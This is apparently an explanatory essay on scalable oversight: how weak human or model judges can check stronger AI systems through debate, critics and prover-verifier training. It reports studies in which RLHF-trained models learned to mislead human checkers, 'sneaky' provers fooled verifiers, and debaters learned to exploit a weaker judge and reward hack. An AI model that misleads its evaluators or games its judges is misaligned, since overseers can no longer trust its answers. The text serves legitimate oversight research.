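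Agreement between experts can be evidence even when their judgments aren't completely independent. Suppose the first expert has an 80% chance of being right, and someone who reads their reasoning endorses it 90% of the time when it is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong. The reader's endorsement then raises the probability that the first expert is right to 89%. An overseer who consults several copies of a model would need to know figures like these. Levy objects that a novice usually can't find them out, because scientists constantly and properly rely on one another's work, and it takes knowledge of the field to tell when they rely on it too much.

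Evidence of bias is easier to obtain. Goldman cites a 1999 review of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Such evidence is a reason to discount a source but not to believe its rival, and it does not help when a whole field shares a bias.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice in 2001 could not work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about such predictions must have knowledge that the novice lacks. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of thousands and the patient recovers.

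A model's track record is stronger evidence when the next question is similar to those it has already answered. If a model has answered 300 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, the overseer can be about 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than 1% of questions drawn in the same way. The overseer can't infer such a limit from the record for questions that differ in some important respect, including those that nobody could ever check. A human simulator, which says what a human would believe rather than what it knows, would have a perfect record on everything the overseer can see and could still be wrong about the rest.

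Levy points out that even a mechanic's record is easier to judge for repairs than for maintenance. A driver can tell that new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Safety work is often more like maintenance. If a model recommends a precaution and no disaster follows, the precaution may have worked or been unnecessary.

Goldman hopes that novices can extend their trust from experts with proven records to the people those experts train or recommend. Levy agrees that people do this, but argues that it only extends the trust they already have. Someone who starts out trusting the wrong institutions will apply the same tests and choose the wrong experts. For an overseer, a reliable model's recommendation of a stronger one is evidence only if the first model has a record of judging stronger models well.

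### No proof checker for philosophy

Some of the questions an overseer most needs to answer cannot be checked against results. Whether an AI should be allowed to take a certain risk on humanity's behalf is partly a philosophical question, and no experiment will settle it. Dai has asked how Hubinger's comparison could apply to philosophy, where there are no practical results to reward or for markets to anticipate. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Dai discussed whether people must solve "metaphilosophy", the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, before they can trust AIs on crucial questions about the long-term future.

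A program such as Lean can check a mathematical proof, but nobody can describe a good philosophical argument precisely enough for a program to check it. Developers can train a model to imitate human philosophical judgments, but those judgments are themselves in doubt. Dai also worries that people accept mistaken ideas easily and are hard to talk out of them. Philosophers have disagreed for generations, often with great confidence on each side, so a persuasive model might convince people of a wrong answer.

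One reply is that people would have to use their own judgment even if a human philosopher offered the solution. In principle, one could simulate a group of thoughtful people and let them work on a question for thousands of years. Someone would still have to verify the simulation, but that is at least a technical problem. However, nobody can yet simulate a person this way, and HCH, the idealised group of people consulting copies of themselves, also requires assuming that human reasoning is reliable.

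Irving is more hopeful that people can make progress on the philosophical problems that matter, or at least recognise the questions they cannot yet answer and use AI for the others. Dai objects that telling which questions they cannot yet answer may itself require philosophical judgment.

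## How well do weak judges do in experiments?

Experimenters can only score a judge on questions that have agreed answers, so they use questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. Usually, some judges read a debate between two models, while others hear from a single model, called the consultant, which argues for one answer. The experimenters then compare how often each group picks the right answer. Some experimenters also ask judges to answer without any help.

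How debate compares with consultancy depends heavily on how the consultant gets its answer. In many experiments, researchers assign the consultant an answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant then scores 50%, so a debate that gets judges to 70% looks successful. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it considers right. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it scores 75%, so the same debate looks worse than consultancy.

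### Stories the judge could not read

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories several thousand words long. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges with little time short arguments for competing answers, but the arguments did not improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let human debaters quote from a story that the judge could not see. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Model judges' accuracy rose from 48% without help to 76% with debates, and human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88%.

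Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and images, where the judge could usually see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy by a smaller margin on these tasks and did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

When the judge can't see the text, debaters can help by quoting it. If the question is why a character left home, and one sentence of the story gives the reason, a debater can answer it by quoting that sentence. The judge could already understand the sentence but lacked access to it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from finding evidence rather than checking it better. A second debater also helps when the first leaves out evidence.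 According to Zhang and colleagues, many mistakes in the consultancies with human consultants happened because the consultant obscured the relevant passage.

The judges also had the advantage that the arguments in these experiments consisted mainly of verified quotations, as Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. The judges could take the quotations as genuine and only had to decide what they showed. An overseer has no such guarantee when a stronger model says that a statistical method suits the data.

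### One model's advice is hard to improve on

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested people against the harder baseline of open consultancy. In the first experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who could talk to it were right only 69% of the time. Showing them the model's arguments for both answers raised this to 73%, which was not clearly different from the model's 75%.

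In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew that it was usually right, and spent about 20 minutes per question checking online. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Anyone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%.

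People were more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong, though their confidence rose more for right answers. Many said they trusted an answer because they had found nothing against it, which is weak evidence if they checked the wrong points. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that on average only 39% of its suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Someone who follows up the other points may confirm several true claims and become more confident in a false conclusion.

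Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who asked the model more were right less often, and those who asked it nothing did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. If a person knows the answers to 20 questions out of 100 and the model is right on 75% of the rest, this strategy gives 20 + 0.75 × 80 = 80 right answers without the person checking any of the model's answers. The advantage over the model alone disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

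Debate has done better in experiments with people when it is compared with an easier baseline. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims about little-known technologies, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead heard a consultant, whose assigned claim was wrong half the time, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is encouraging because it overcame beliefs people already held, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also rose from 50.6% to 58.4% on related questions the debate had not covered, but that increase could easily be due to chance.

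Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining verdicts significantly helped groups of models. When identical models discussed a debate, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than a lone judge with the wrong answer was to correct it. The reverse was true in groups of different models. Results for single model judges were also mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that fall may be due to chance.

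### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy and showed the judge the whole problem:

1. A strong model, the proposer, solves the problem and argues for its answer.
2. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and gives its reasons.
3. Both may add a second statement.
4. A weaker model judges whether the proposer's answer is correct.

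The consultancy has no critic. Neither side has to defend a position it thinks is false. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Running test cases or comparing grids shows whether an answer is correct.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 because a judge can get high accuracy by always giving whichever verdict is more often right. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who accepts all of them is 70% accurate. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for recognising correct answers and one for recognising incorrect ones. The judge who accepts every answer gets 82% on the first and 0% on the second, so its macro-F1 is 41%.

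| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
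| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings. When the judge received simpler instructions, the gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points because consultancy worked better, while the gains in the other two changed so little that the difference could be due to chance. Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones. Accepting fewer wrong answers matters if developers use the verdicts for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the reasoning that led to it.

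The strong model was better at judging answers than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two in which debate had no effect. That advantage therefore cannot by itself explain why debate helped in some pairings and not others. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better at judging answers than the weak judge was on its own, and when the judge tested what the critic said.

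In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, or better by less than a point. These judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic, and tended to summarise its objection instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. For gpt-oss-20B, the share was 67% to 82% without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, it was 61% to 67% without a critic and 25% to 53% with one. In the successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 78% of correct verdicts, with or without a critic.

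Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough on its own. Elasky and colleagues treat the explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings to test it on.

The critic's first message accounted for the whole gain. In the successful pairings, leaving out the later statements gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, so a single critique can replace the full exchange and takes less computation. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming tasks, which suggests that the benefit came from an independent check and not just from more computation.

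In the theory of debate, by contrast, the models need many rounds to narrow a dispute to something the judge can check. These tasks may not need many rounds, because if a program fails on a particular input, the critic can name that input at once. The result also gives little evidence about training, where longer exchanges might teach the models something even if they do not change the verdict.

After seeing the critic, judges in the successful pairings scored within three points of the critic's own score, so they became about as good as the critic at judging answers, but not much better. An overseer who uses this method has to trust the critic to notice the proposer's mistakes, but no longer has to trust the proposer. Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring in advance whether the critic is better than the judge, which requires problems with known answers.

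Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, got better results when the models collaborated instead of competing. Two models that disagree about a difficult science question look for the exact point in dispute, and either may adopt the other's answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. The setup assumes that one of the two models starts with the right answer, so choosing between them at random would be right 50% of the time.

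However, once the models agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer. According to Jiang and colleagues' analysis, the result then depends mainly on the models and little on the judge. If both models settle on the wrong answer, the judge will probably accept that too. The method assumes that the models reason honestly, which is often what an overseer most wants to test.

### Training for approval and training for checkability

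The models in the experiments so far were mostly not trained to persuade their judges. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied the effects of such training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They rewarded a model for answers that people, or a stand-in trained on people's ratings, would approve of, without telling it to deceive anyone. After the training, people who had three to ten minutes to check an answer approved the model's work more often, although it was not correct more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about stories and 18 points on programming tasks.

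Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, using a program to check its final answers. The model solved more problems, but it began solving each one in several ways, and its solutions eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

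As a remedy, they trained the model, or prover, against a much smaller verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier versions of the prover.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". When helpful, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. When sneaky, it earns a reward for incorrect ones that do.
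3. A fresh verifier trains on a mixture that includes the new solutions, and the process repeats.

After several rounds, the prover solved more problems than it had at the start, and people found its helpful solutions just as easy to check as before. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only to be correct, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

The verifiers also became harder to fool. After the first round, the researchers found no weakness in a verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, at least within the 8,000 training steps they allowed. Attacks on a verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power kept succeeding for several rounds. The method worked badly if the verifier was too small. It also worked badly if the verifier was as large as the prover, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the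 mistakes of a similar model. Kirchner and colleagues describe their goals as completeness and soundness, but they tested soundness only against their own attacks.

Surprisingly, people benefited even though the prover had trained only to convince a small model. But given more than 45 seconds, they could have checked the school mathematics without that help. The experiment therefore shows that training can make solutions easier to check, but not that it can help people judge reasoning they would not understand even with unlimited time. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to detect over the rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

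Researchers have since begun to train models using debate. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Wells and colleagues found in 2026 that training debaters with a weaker judge improved accuracy on math problems, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues reported the first evidence that training with debate leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on another model's ratings. Reward hacking is when a model earns its reward without doing what its developers wanted. The two findings are consistent if debate makes a judge harder, but not impossible, to exploit.

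### Judging research proposals

Answers in mathematics and programming can be tested, but an overseer who delegates safety research also has to judge which ideas are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, with strong confidence, scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

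The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the first researcher 77% of the time. They based this estimate on which proposal scored higher among people who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. Agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs in which one of these people had scored both proposals.

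With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%. The paper tests 19 models, and the best of 19 random guessers would probably score close to 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was not just guessing, since Baig and colleagues found that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Every other model scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests.

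Some of the models' errors had little to do with the quality of the research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question improved their scores by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

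The human judgments are not a very reliable standard either. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and the selection of confident judgments, and the 77% applies to pairs chosen because someone saw a clear difference. Nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which were useful, so researchers who agreed could still have been wrong. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objects that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had no web search, so neither may have given a considered opinion.

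*InsightPro* (2026) reports a better result for a different task. Three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas from 12 fields. On average, GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores, and the experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another's, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The model matched the experts on importance, novelty and other qualities, but not on soundness, where the experts also disagreed most. An overseer probably needs the most help with soundness, because an idea can look important and new and still not work.

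When a task has a reliable numerical score, an AI agent can try many ideas and keep the best, so judging in advance which ideas are promising matters less. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people could delegate such tasks even to an untrusted AI, since anyone can check the score. The overseer would then be trusting the measurement instead of the researcher. People would still have to decide what to measure, and some things are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will still work on a more capable model.

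### Questions with an answer key

Experimenters can use only questions that someone has already answered, but an overseer most needs help with questions that no one has. If a critic proves reliable on programming tasks with known answers, using it to judge an experimental design means assuming that its ability carries over. Elasky and colleagues hope that it does, but they leave this for later work.

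The gaps in ability were also mostly modest. Their judges could solve more than half of the programming tasks alone, and GPT-5.2 was correct about 85% of the time before it read any debate. The gap was much larger on the logic puzzles, and debate still helped there, but a judge can test a proposed rule against the example grids even if it could not have found the rule itself. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, who judged answers about surgery and law without training in either, were closer to an overseer who cannot follow the subject, and the help they received made no difference. Engels and colleagues covered much larger gaps only by extrapolating from trends.

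Using models as debaters may also have made debate look easier to judge than it would be against a determined liar. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that models argue more effectively for what they already believe, and that models trained to be helpful often refuse to defend a wrong answer. Both tendencies help the debater arguing for the right answer, and training a model to win debates could remove them.

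Few of these tasks allow an obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can find the false step. A faulty program fails on at least one input, and a wrong rule for a puzzle usually conflicts with one of the examples. In the debates with Claude Opus 4.5, each side had three turns of at most 100 words. The physics debates in which Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem were much longer.

Experimenters could test whether judges recognise that neither debater knows the answer, or whether they believe the one that argues more confidently. For example, the experimenters could multiply two large primes, give the debaters the product, and ask whether the smaller prime lies in a certain range. The experimenters would know the answer because they chose the primes, but neither debater could work it out.
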